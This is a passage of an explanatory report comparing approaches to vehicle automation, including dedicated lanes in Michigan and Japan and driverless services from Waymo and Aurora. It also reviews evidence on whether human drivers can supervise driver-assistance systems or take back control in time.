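A month later, on 21 May, the board of commissioners of Washtenaw County, which includes Ann Arbor, voted unanimously to oppose both the corridor and any toll lanes on motorways through the county. In the resolution, quoted in Transport Topics' *Michigan County Board Opposes I-94 Self-Driving Corridor*, the commissioners worried that fees would fall hardest on "low-income and marginalized communities". Michigan has no toll roads, and they saw the fee as a policy change with consequences well beyond one lane. The state replied that it had no record of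 the county objecting during the public comment period and that it would keep talking.

It is hard to tell what the pilot achieved. The state planned to end it in December 2025, but Cavnue had described a two-year test starting in July 2024, which would have lasted until mid-2026. In July 2026, the Michigan Department of Transportation's official web page for the project, *I-94 Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Corridor Project*, still listed December 2025 as the "anticipated" end and gave no results or date for the next stage.

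Meanwhile, the state began another large job on the same road. The Michigan Department of Transportation's *Two Restore I-94 project meetings scheduled in February in Wayne County* (2026) announced a rebuild of the motorway between Interstate 275 and US-12, to start in late February 2026 and finish by 2029. This stretch lies inside the planned corridor, just east of the pilot. Crews could perhaps install the poles and posts while the road is torn up. Either way, a continuous lane from Ann Arbor to Detroit looks unlikely before the end of the decade.

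Cavnue also has projects in Texas and Georgia. The Manchester Times' *Tennessee selects company to steer state's first smart road pilot* describes another in West Tennessee, which focuses on collecting data and assessing the benefits to freight.

### Japan's night-time lane for lorries

Japan started with lorries because it is running short of drivers. On 3 March 2025 its transport ministry opened priority lanes on about 100 km of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, between the Surugawan-Numazu and Hamamatsu service areas, for a trial of about a year. Automated vehicles had priority in one of the three lanes in each direction from 10 p.m. on weekdays until 5 a.m. the next morning (The Japan Times, 2025). Other drivers could use the lane but had to avoid obstructing the marked test vehicles.

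The motorway's operator had practical reasons for the choice. METI's *自動運転車用レーンの設定区間*, a slide from the economy ministry on the lane's location, notes that this section has six lanes, plenty of capacity and fewer junctions than the older Tomei Expressway nearby, where repair works keep closing lanes. According to the slide, the left lane is preferable because a vehicle in trouble can pull straight onto the hard shoulder. In Japan, where traffic keeps left, this is the slow lane, next to the slip roads. Michigan's planners chose the opposite side of the carriageway to avoid merging traffic, and accepted a poorer place to stop. A driverless lorry needs the shoulder more, because nobody is on board to move it after a failure.

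Most of the lorries that companies tested on the Shin-Tomei still had a human supervising. Awan (2025), in *Tier IV successfully tests autonomous trucks on highway priority lanes*, reported that the software company Tier IV had tested lorries built by Isuzu and Mitsubishi Fuso. In February 2026 the parcel company Yamato Transport sent a semi-trailer on two round trips between Tokyo and Osaka, about 500 km each way, and the lorry drove at "Level 2+" for 100 km of the Shin-Tomei, according to the trade magazine Prime Mover. A group led by the trading company Toyota Tsusho ran a Level 2 semi-trailer on the Shin-Tomei and Tomei from mid-February to mid-March, according to EVMagz. None of these runs was driverless, although TuSimple had expected the government to allow driverless lorries on the Shin-Tomei from 2026.

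*自動運転車とのインフラ連携の取組について*, a 2026 presentation by the transport ministry (MLIT) on linking automated vehicles with roads, found that the priority lane had no marked effect on how other people drove. It compared October 2024, before the lane opened, with October 2025. The share of heavy vehicles using the left lane rose by at most three percentage points in any hour of the night, and didn't change between 4 and 5 a.m. The ministry put this down partly to the small number of automated lorries. Other drivers could also easily leave the lane free, because the motorway carried only about 700 to 1,100 vehicles an hour at those times, roughly three quarters of them heavy. The trial therefore can't show how drivers would react to giving up a lane in congested traffic.

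The lorries left a service area, merged, cruised, exited and parked hands-off, and the ministry reported no major fault in the automated system. People still had to intervene at times because of other road users. One driver had parked in an acceleration lane, and others merged so close that there was a risk of contact. A lorry that had been travelling at 80 km/h spent more than a minute behind a vehicle doing less than 70 that would not let it past. A dedicated lane should prevent these encounters, but they still happened in this lane, where other drivers were only asked to be courteous. Those on board the test lorries wanted the public to know more about the lane.

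The ministry planned a second trial for 2026 on about 40 km of the Tohoku Expressway north of Tokyo, with the same hours. Merging there is harder because the acceleration lanes are about 200 m long, compared with 500 m on the Shin-Tomei. The trial is also open to large trailers and passenger cars, and participating companies must share the cost. Isuzu plans to start a business with automated lorries and buses in the fiscal year 2027. In the long term, the ministry envisions driverless operation as the norm for long-distance lorries on motorways.

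### Autoflow Road

The ministry has a separate and much more radical plan, called Autoflow Road, which would give automated freight vehicles their own road in the median of existing motorways or underneath them. The vehicles would have no drivers, and no other motorists would use the road. The ministry wants the first sections, between Tokyo and Osaka, in the mid-2030s. It tested the idea on a research institute's track from November 2025 to February 2026, according to The Japan Times (2025).

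The ministry forecasts that Japan will lack the capacity to transport 940 million tonnes of goods in fiscal year 2030, and it expects Autoflow Road to cover 8 to 22% of that shortfall, or roughly 75 to 210 million tonnes. The wide range suggests that much is still undecided, and the road would open several years after 2030. The ministry set up a consortium in May 2025 to work on the business model and the technology, and 104 private companies had joined by the end of July, according to an English outline from MLIT.

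Autoflow Road is based on complete separation, but it lacks the main attraction of the Michigan and Shin-Tomei projects, which is that the lane already exists.

### Lanes that keep other drivers out

China has planned some new motorways with lanes for automated vehicles. The motorway between Beijing and Xiong'an, a new city south-west of the capital, opened in stages between 2021 and 2023, and its planners intended the two innermost of its eight lanes for automated driving. Zhejiang province announced a similar lane for its motorway from Hangzhou to Ningbo. Neither road is known to bar ordinary cars from those lanes in daily use, so both are mainly examples of planning for dedicated lanes.

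The American and Japanese projects are easier to compare.

| Project | Who may use the lane | When | Who pays | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-15, San Diego | Demonstration vehicles only | A few days in August 1997 | US government and consortium members | Ended |
| I-94 pilot, 3 miles | All but lorries; test vehicles alone during tests | Tests on weekdays, 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. | Cavnue | Opened 2024; state planned to end it in December 2025 |
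| I-94 corridor, 39 miles | Everyone at first except lorries; perhaps only automated and connected vehicles later | All day | Cavnue, perhaps with user fees | Federal clearance in April 2025 |
| Shin-Tomei, 100 km | Everyone, with priority for test vehicles | Weeknights, 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. | Run by ministries and the motorway operator | Trial from March 2025 |
| Tohoku, 40 km | Everyone, with priority for test vehicles | Weeknights, 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. | Costs shared with participating companies | Planned for 2026 |
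| Autoflow Road | Automated freight vehicles only | Not settled | Not settled | Track tests done; first sections due in the mid-2030s |

Hardly any of these lanes exclude ordinary traffic. San Diego's did for a few days, Michigan's pilot does during some test hours, and Autoflow Road is only a plan. Road authorities have reason to hold back, because with so few automated vehicles, a closed lane would be nearly empty while drivers whose taxes had paid for it queued alongside. Washtenaw County's commissioners objected even to a lane that would at first be open to everyone.

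Driverless lorries already share some American motorways with other traffic, which weakens the argument that automated vehicles need protection from human drivers. The argument that reserved lanes would let automated vehicles travel closer together still largely holds, because even a lorry that can cope with a car cutting in has to drop back when it happens.

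## Route three: starting with driverless vehicles in limited areas

Waymo's taxis and the lorries of Aurora, an American company that automates freight, already run on ordinary public roads with nobody driving. They have no reserved lane and no customer in the driving seat ready to take over. Their developers keep the task manageable by limiting where the vehicles go.

### The case against a human backup

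The argument for this route starts from the claim that drivers become worse at supervising a system as it improves. A driver whose car makes a mistake every few minutes has to watch it. If the mistakes come once a month, watching is dull and seems pointless, so the driver picks up a phone and is badly prepared for the mistake that does come. If that is right, supervised assistance does not lead gradually to driverless operation, because the most dangerous stage comes just before the system is good enough to need no supervisor.

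A developer can avoid that stretch by building a system that never relies on a person for safety and starting it in an area small enough for it to handle. The developer then widens the area, while the passenger's role stays the same. Driverless miles also show how the software performs alone, which supervised miles cannot. People who cannot drive can use the service too. According to X, the Google laboratory where the car project was developed, the first fully self-driving trip on public roads took Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, from a park to a doctor's office.

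In return, the developer gives up the early income that driver assistance brings the carmakers.

### Google's employee trial

Google's car project, which later became Waymo, first planned to take the carmakers' route. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the company had seen motorway automation as a quick way to market, according to Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*.

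Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes what changed the company's mind. In the autumn of 2012 the company lent Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. They drove themselves onto the motorway, settled into one lane and switched the system on. They had signed forms promising to pay attention all the time and knew that a camera was filming them. According to Crider (2020), Krafcik later added that there were dozens of volunteers, chosen for their long commutes, and that anyone who broke the rules would lose the car.

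The volunteers liked the system. One had enough energy left after work to exercise and cook dinner. But they soon stopped paying attention, and one turned round to search the back seat for a laptop at 65 mph (105 km/h). Others napped or put on make-up, according to Reuters. Google considered ways of keeping drivers engaged, and looked at research on how long people need to take back control. It concluded that holding a bored person's attention was probably as hard as building a car that needed no attention, and chose to build such a car.

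This is an anecdote from a company explaining its own strategy. Google gave no count of how many volunteers misbehaved or how often, and Krafcik joined the project only in 2015. Still, the volunteers had signed a promise, were on camera and stood to lose a free car, and some fell asleep anyway. The trial is weaker evidence against today's hands-free systems, which track the driver's eyes and give warnings, because Google mentions no such warnings in its account.

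### How a driverless service expands

Before expanding into a new area, a developer maps it. Staff drive the streets in a vehicle that records them, and the developer turns the recordings into a detailed map of lanes, signals and kerbs, which driverless vehicles can compare with what their sensors detect. Mapping used to take a lot of manual work, but Aurora (2026) reports that its software can now produce most of a new route's map after a single manual drive.

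The vehicle then drives itself with a trained specialist on board. Developers repeat this step for each new place and vehicle. In July 2026 Waymo was running its newest model, the Hyundai Ioniq 5, with specialists aboard, although Waymo's software had long been driving other cars without them. This is also supervised automation, but the supervisors are paid to watch, and the stage ends before any customer depends on the system.

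Before removing the specialist, the developer completes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that the vehicle is safe enough within its operating limits. Aurora ran more than four million tests before one software release. When it switched to a new lorry and new hardware, it had to complete the safety case for both before running without anybody behind the wheel, according to Trucks, Parts, Service. Kodiak said in September 2026 that its safety case for long-distance driverless lorries was 93% complete and that it hoped to start by the end of the year, as Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) reported. Such percentages come from the companies, which in the United States largely write their own safety cases.

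Passengers come next. Waymo usually admits its own employees first, then invited members of the public, then everyone. It opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa in October 2026, after hundreds of thousands of rides by invited passengers, according to the company.

The developer then relaxes one limit at a time. Aurora's first driverless software covered Dallas to Houston. The second release added night driving, the third added the road to El Paso, and the fourth added Phoenix and driving in rain, fog and heavy wind. Weather had held up Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025.

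#### What the remote staff do

A driverless vehicle will sometimes meet a situation it cannot resolve, such as a street blocked by a removal van, and a person can then help remotely. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which this person gives the vehicle information or advice, from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes. Waymo says its staff provide remote assistance. They might confirm which side of the van is clear, and the software decides how to drive past it.

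Waymo's cars in California stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times between July and September 2026, according to Hubbard's (2026) analysis of data from the state's utilities regulator, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That is about four stops per hundred rides, or roughly one every 200 miles, the same rate per mile as in the previous quarter.

These cars still need people to help them continue a trip. If the answer is slow, the car waits, whereas an eyes-off car needs its driver to respond within seconds while it is still moving. A driverless car can wait only if it recognises that it is in difficulty and finds a safe place to stop, which is much easier on a side street than in a motorway lane.

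### Half a million rides a week

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020. Its growth since 2024 is easiest to follow in the weekly paid rides it reports, as collected by Oh, a journalist at Sherwood News, in InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* and by the forecasting site FutureSearch.

| Date | Paid rides per week |
|---|---|
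| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "over half a million" |

Waymo now runs commercial services in 15 American cities, and its cars drive about 6 million miles a week. It has not published a ride figure since March, but Californian data suggest that growth slowed but did not stop. Weekly rides in the state fell in the summer, then reached about 357,000 in September, 50% more than a year earlier. California may account for as much as 70% of Waymo's rides, so the service is much more concentrated than the number of cities suggests.

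By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver in the five metropolitan areas that its safety analysis covers. It calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, a reduction of 82%. The company did the analysis itself, and the result depends on its estimate of how many injury crashes human drivers would have had on the same roads. But the difference is large, and it is the best evidence so far that this route can produce safe vehicles. It is weaker evidence about motorways, because most of the driving was on city streets.

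After abandoning its motorway product, Waymo concentrated on city streets and returned to motorways late and cautiously. Employees began taking driverless motorway rides in Phoenix in January 2024, when Waymo (2024) estimated that the motorway would make a trip from the airport to northern Scottsdale up to 50% faster. Employees in Los Angeles began a year later (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Waymo first offered motorway rides to the public in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area (Waymo, *Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025). A year later it suspended them everywhere, after California barred its driverless cars from the state's motorways because they had driven into roadworks (Walford, *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, 2026).

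This route also has stages, but they are places and conditions, such as a suburb, a city, night, rain and then the motorway, and the passenger never has to learn a new role.

### Driverless lorries on American motorways

Freight companies have reversed Waymo's order by starting with motorways. A long-distance lorry spends nearly all its time on them, often on the same route, so a developer can leave out most city streets and still have something to sell. Paxton (2026) points out in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* that this makes the job look easy to automate, although many companies that tried it in the early 2020s failed. The approach is a mixed one, because the lorries start on motorways but have no supervising driver. They also drive the short stretches of ordinary road between the motorway and a freight terminal.

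Aurora began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks Paccar, which built the lorries, asked for an observer in the cab because it was concerned about prototype parts, according to Trucking Dive. The observer was not there to drive, so Aurora still counted the miles as driverless. It had covered nearly 440,000 of them before its new fleet started work in July 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*. Somebody was probably in the cab for nearly all of those miles.

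The new lorries, built by International, run without an observer. On longer routes, a roadside specialist may ride in the back to deal with problems such as a burst tyre, but does not monitor the driving, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). If nobody is aboard, the lorry should pull over somewhere safe and wait for help. Its sensors can detect objects up to a kilometre away, which gives about 34 seconds' warning at 65 mph.

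Aurora offers ten routes, apparently counting each direction separately: Dallas–Houston, Dallas–Laredo, Fort Worth–El Paso, El Paso–Phoenix and Fort Worth–Phoenix. Its lorries without observers started on the Dallas–Houston route, according to Lockridge (2026), and Aurora plans to use them on the others. The company had only ten driverless lorries in December 2025 (*4Q25 Shareholder Letter*, 2026) and aimed for 200 by the end of 2026.

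The Fort Worth–Phoenix route shows why freight companies are interested. The journey is about 1,000 miles, which takes 16 hours at an average of 62 mph. American rules limit lorry drivers to 11 hours of driving before a 10-hour rest, so a single driver needs about 26 hours. A driverless lorry that made the trip without resting would cut the journey time by nearly 40%, and Aurora puts the saving at almost half.

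Aurora's driverless lorries still have a short safety record. The company reported no collisions attributed to its system in their first 250,000 driverless miles, but American lorries are involved in a fatal crash only about once in tens of millions of miles, so that distance is too short to compare fatal crash rates. By July 2026, Aurora's lorries had driven as far without a driver as Waymo's cars drive in half a day.

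### Cost, slow growth and private cars

Opponents of this route object to the cost of the vehicles, which a taxi can spread over far more miles than a private car. Waymo's newest purpose-built taxi, the Ojai, has 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidar units. That is 42% fewer sensors than before, and each vehicle costs an estimated $75,000, according to Rallies' *Alphabet Guides $180B CapEx After 31% EPS Gain*, a digest for investors. Waymo's cars averaged roughly 1,000 miles a week each in mid-2026. At that rate, a taxi that lasted five years would cover about 250,000 miles, and the vehicle would cost 30 cents a mile.

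However, Waymo earns nothing on miles without a passenger, which made up 47.9% of its miles in California between July and September, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Allowing for this, the vehicle costs about 58 cents for each mile with a passenger, or about $2.50 for an average Californian ride of 4.25 miles. If the estimate of $75,000 is right, the price of the car is a modest part of the fare. The operator must also pay for charging, cleaning, repairs and remote staff, and Walford reports that Waymo's rides cost more on average than those of Uber or Lyft. For now Waymo relies on investors, and it raised $16 billion from them early in 2026, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*.

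Expanding area by area is also slow. GM's hands-free map covers more than 750,000 miles of road, whereas Waymo's zone in Las Vegas covered 24 square miles in October 2026. Supporters reply that each new place takes less time to open than the last. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas in about a week that month, and in some cities it has gone from mapping to paid rides within months. Delays are often due to a lack of local rules for robotaxis, which better software won't fix. Waymo does not expect to carry its first passengers in Toronto until 2028. Service may reach thinly populated areas much later, because taxis need many customers close together.

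The hardest objection to answer is that a taxi service does nothing for people who go on driving their own cars, and private cars do most of the driving. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and at its current rate Waymo accounts for about one mile in 10,000. A supervised system can reach hundreds of thousands of private drivers within a few years. In freight, the route is already moving towards customers owning the vehicles. Aurora plans to sell lorries from 2027, and the haulier Hirschbach has signed a preliminary agreement to buy 500. For cars, Waymo and Toyota agreed in 2025 to explore using Waymo's technology in privately owned vehicles. A household would want such a car to work on all its usual trips, including those outside the mapped cities. Otherwise, someone would have to drive part of the way.

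## Can drivers supervise automation or take back control in time?

The case for starting with driverless vehicles rests partly on the claim that people supervise a system less well as it improves. If that claim is wrong, carmakers can keep extending driver assistance with the driver as a safeguard, and opening robotaxi services city by city looks needlessly slow. Psychologists studied the problem in factories and cockpits long before cars could steer themselves.

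### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) sets out the classic argument, using the example of people who run industrial plants. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Someone who has only watched for a long time may have become a novice again. Yet operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running. They also lack a feel for what has just been happening. People who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their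 shift to get it.

Watching automation is no easier, because laboratory studies from around 1950 found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing them. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

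Drivers differ from plant operators in ways that weaken the argument. They still drive by hand on other roads, they have more to watch on a motorway than an operator has on a dial, and they can stop the car, whereas some plants are costly or dangerous to shut down. But failures develop faster on a road. For those that develop within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response without human involvement. Today's drivers also learned to drive without automation. Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would lack. People who learn to drive in assisted cars could lack manual skills in the same way.

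A supervising driver may not be looking when something goes wrong, and an eyes-off driver may take too long to understand the situation after a takeover request. These two problems call for different evidence.

### Autopilot and the 2023 recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator, found detailed evidence of failed supervision when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot. Autopilot combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver must supervise it. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators set aside 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully on or the facts were unclear. In 211 of the others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those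 211 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. This was at least five seconds in 59 crashes and at least ten in 19. In the crashes where they could also reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged. NHTSA called the company an "industry outlier" because it checked on drivers only weakly but let them use Autopilot very freely. Autopilot also resisted when drivers tried to adjust the steering by hand, and its steering switched off if they persisted. In another 111 crashes, drivers seem to have switched off the automatic steering this way without realising, while cruise control stayed on.

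Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023. In its filing, which NHTSA quotes, the company accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla issued a software update with stronger controls and warnings, which nearly 99% of the cars had received by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In April 2024 NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into whether the update worked.

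The investigation is good evidence of how supervision fails, but it can't show how often. It started from crashes, so it didn't count the hazards that Autopilot drivers saw and avoided. It also examined a system with unusually weak safeguards, and supervision might fail less often with stronger ones.

### Hands-free Fords and Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Ford's BlueCruise, a hands-free motorway system that monitors the driver, has stronger safeguards, but in early 2024 two Mustang Mach-E cars using it hit stationary vehicles on motorways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither driver tried to brake, according to the trade site CBT News. The San Antonio driver was looking at the infotainment display just before the impact at 74 mph (119 km/h), according to Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation*. The Philadelphia driver was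 impaired by alcohol. Moments before the Philadelphia crash, another motorist had swerved round the stopped cars and hit the barriers, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), so the hazard was hard to avoid even for someone who saw it.

In March 2026 the board concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation (NTSB, 2026). It also found that Ford's monitoring did not deal effectively with distraction, that drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and that an updated version would not have prevented either crash. Two crashes, one with a drunk driver, are little evidence of how often hands-free driving goes wrong, but they show that a driver may not be ready to brake even when the car is monitoring them.

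Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) extends supervised assistance beyond the motorway. It obeys traffic signals and changes lanes in cities, but the driver must still watch. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare that degrade the cameras the system depends on. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the car either failed to detect the problem or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later software update might have made a difference in three of the nine. The agency opened a fuller investigation in March. Its July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), raises the possibility that drivers did not know FSD had met conditions it couldn't handle, or that they had to intervene. This resembles Bainbridge's hidden fault, because the car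 appears to drive normally until it fails.

NHTSA is also investigating 2.9 million FSD cars after more than 50 reports of traffic violations, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The same article cites 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. The videos cannot establish how common this is, but they suggest that some drivers get past the safeguards.

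A system may be reported as "engaged" in a crash that it did not cause. According to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), the driver in a 2026 Texas crash that killed a woman in her home had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the software was not to blame. In its visibility investigation, NHTSA counts any crash in which FSD was on at any point in the preceding 15 seconds. At 130 km/h a car covers more than 540 metres in that time, and the driver may have taken over long before the impact.

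Outsiders often can't tell whether drivers can supervise automation or take back control in time. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths involving Teslas that were stopped in live lanes with driver assistance engaged, and Tesla had redacted the reasons. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes the same kind of redaction in the report on another fatal crash.

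### Crash rates with and without assistance

Researchers have to compare cars that have supervised assistance with similar cars that don't to learn whether it prevents more crashes than it causes. In *Convenience or safety system*, Cicchino (2024) made this comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. The study used police-reported crashes from 17 states and mileage from odometer readings for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. It counted only rear-end collisions and unintended lane departures, the crashes that assistance might prevent.

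The comparison cars had only emergency systems: automatic emergency braking for rear-end collisions and, for lane departures, a system that steers the car back when it drifts. Cicchino left out rear-end crashes for the BMWs because those with adaptive cruise control also had better emergency braking. The analysis allowed for driver age and sex, state and model year. In the table, a ratio of 1 means assistance made no difference, and the brackets give the 95% confidence interval.

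| Crash type | Motorways | Roads with limits up to 35 mph (56 km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

The Nissans with assistance crashed a quarter less on motorways, but they also crashed less on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane centring mostly doesn't work. Something other than the system therefore probably contributed. The difference in lane departures was larger in the dark, which suggests that better headlights helped, and people who pay for optional assistance may also drive differently. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that supervised assistance prevents crashes. An earlier comparison of GM cars with and without Super Cruise, which Cicchino summarises, also found no meaningful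 difference in motorway crash risk.

The study can't rule out a modest effect in either direction, because the assisted Rogues had only 69 lane-departure crashes on motorways and nobody knew whether the system was on at the time. Both makers have also since replaced these early hands-on designs. The study found no sign of the rise in crashes that critics of supervised driving might expect, but this is limited reassurance, since the critics expect the danger to grow as the systems get better.

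Automatic emergency braking has a much stronger record. It roughly halved rear-end crashes among the Rogues, and studies of many makes found reductions of 49% to 50%. Systems that correct a drift out of the lane show a smaller benefit, about 7% to 12% of relevant crashes. Cars with lane centring usually have emergency braking too, so it is easy to credit lane centring with crashes that braking prevented.

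Lane centring also has less potential to prevent crashes. In 2021 only 6% of police-reported crashes in the United States were rear-end collisions or unintended lane departures on interstate motorways. A perfect system that drivers used half the time on those roads could prevent 3% of crashes, and emergency braking already prevents some of those. IIHS president David Harkey compared supervised assistance to convenience features such as power windows and heated seats (IIHS, 2024).

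### Why crashes per mile mislead

Carmakers often prefer a simpler comparison, the number of miles driven per crash with the system on against the number without it. The road alone can produce a large difference. Interstates carried 26% of American miles in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes, so the crash rate per mile there was

$$\frac{0.10/0.26}{0.90/0.74} \approx 0.32$$

of the rate on all other roads. A system that did nothing for safety, used only on interstates, would appear to prevent two thirds of crashes if its maker compared it with driving everywhere else. The researcher Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of motorway driving, and the gap between driving with and without Autopilot shrank, as Cicchino notes.

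Drivers and cars differ too. Young drivers crash more often and buy fewer expensive new cars. New cars also have better brakes, headlights and emergency systems than the average car on the road, which is many years older. Comparing cars that have driver assistance with the national average attributes the effects of all these differences to the assistance system.

The definition of a crash matters at least as much. Tesla's published rates typically count only crashes that set off an airbag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar device, according to NHTSA. Airbags deploy in just 18% of police-reported crashes, so comparing one fleet's airbag crashes with another's police-reported crashes would make the first look more than five times safer even if their records were identical. Tesla's count also misses crashes that break the car's antenna or happen without a mobile signal. GM's claim of 700 million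 hands-free miles without a crash "attributed to the system" is narrower still, because it depends on who decides what caused each crash.

Driverless cars are easier to assess because no human shares the driving. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers (GHSA's *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often*, 2026).

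### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

Most research on how quickly eyes-off drivers can return to driving has used simulators. In a typical experiment, a participant reads or plays a game while the simulated car drives, until the car issues a takeover request. The researchers time the participant's response, and vary the length of the warning, the distracting task, the traffic and the urgency of the situation.

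Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in a meta-analysis. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) reused 519 takeover times from it, each the average for one group of participants under one set of conditions. It lists 18 variables that affect takeover time, including the driver's age, the task they were doing and whether the request to take over was a light, a sound or a vibration. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, reports study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall average of 2.72.

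A car at 130 km/h travels 36.1 metres every second, so these times correspond to very different stretches of road.

| Time | What it represents | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 s | Fastest study average | 25 m |
| 2.72 s | Average across studies | 98 m |
| 10 s | Normal minimum wait under the UN regulation | 361 m |
| 19.79 s | Slowest study average | 715 m |

The UN regulation normally gives a driver ten seconds to take over, more than three times the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. But that figure is an average of averages, so it doesn't show how long the slowest people in each group took, and a warning has to work for them too. If nobody responds, a car that waits ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² stops about 19 seconds after the request. In the slowest study, the car would have stopped before the average participant took over. Some of the slow results probably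 come from situations without urgency.

A fast response may also be a poor one, because a driver can take the wheel within two seconds without understanding the reason for the takeover request. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites research showing that takeover time alone does not establish safety, because the driver's mental load and grasp of the situation also affect how well they steer and brake. Simulator evidence is also limited, because results from real cars can differ substantially and people who come to a laboratory to test an automated car presumably expect something to happen.

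The same paper notes that these experiments differ from supervised driving, because many Level 2 drivers on real roads step in without any request. With no request to time from, the paper measures the time from the driver's first action to the system switching off. The figure of 2.72 seconds after an alarm does not measure how long a supervising driver takes to notice a stopped car when no alarm sounds.

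The experiments suggest that most drivers of eyes-off cars can take back control within ten seconds, but some can't. The risk from slow responses depends on what the car does until the driver takes over. The UN regulation requires an eyes-off car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, so its driver has less to do in the most sudden emergencies than someone supervising a driver-assistance system.

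### Cameras, lock-outs and longer warnings

Carmakers and safety researchers have responded to the evidence of inattention in several ways, including monitoring drivers more closely. To earn a good rating from IIHS for its safeguards, a system must monitor the driver's gaze and hands, give visual and audible warnings, and stop the car if the driver ignores them. It must also stay off if the driver has turned off emergency braking.

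In its first ratings of partial driving automation safeguards, IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor (*First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, 2024). Lexus's Teammate was acceptable, GM's Super Cruise was marginal, and both Tesla systems were poor. On driver monitoring alone, no system was good and only two, both Ford's, were acceptable.

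One of those two was BlueCruise in the Mustang Mach-E, the model in both fatal crashes. So even the best monitoring in the group fell short, although the ratings cover cars up to 2024 and makers may have improved their systems since. A camera can track where drivers look but not what they are thinking about, which is the weakness Bainbridge saw in the operator's log.

Another response is to lock out drivers who misuse the system. Tesla's recall update added a suspension from automatic steering for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention, according to the Tesla news site Teslarati. A lock-out gives drivers a reason to pay attention, but it does nothing about the first lapse. Seventeen of the videos NBC found of apparently sleeping drivers date from 2026, when nearly all the recalled cars already had the update.

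Some designs try to keep the driver involved by letting them adjust the steering without switching the system off, which NHTSA found Autopilot did not allow. In an IIHS survey of 1,260 owners, those with shared steering of this kind were 40% to 48% less likely to take their hands off the wheel in demanding situations, according to Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation*. The owners reported their own behaviour, and drivers who were already careful may have been more likely to choose those cars.

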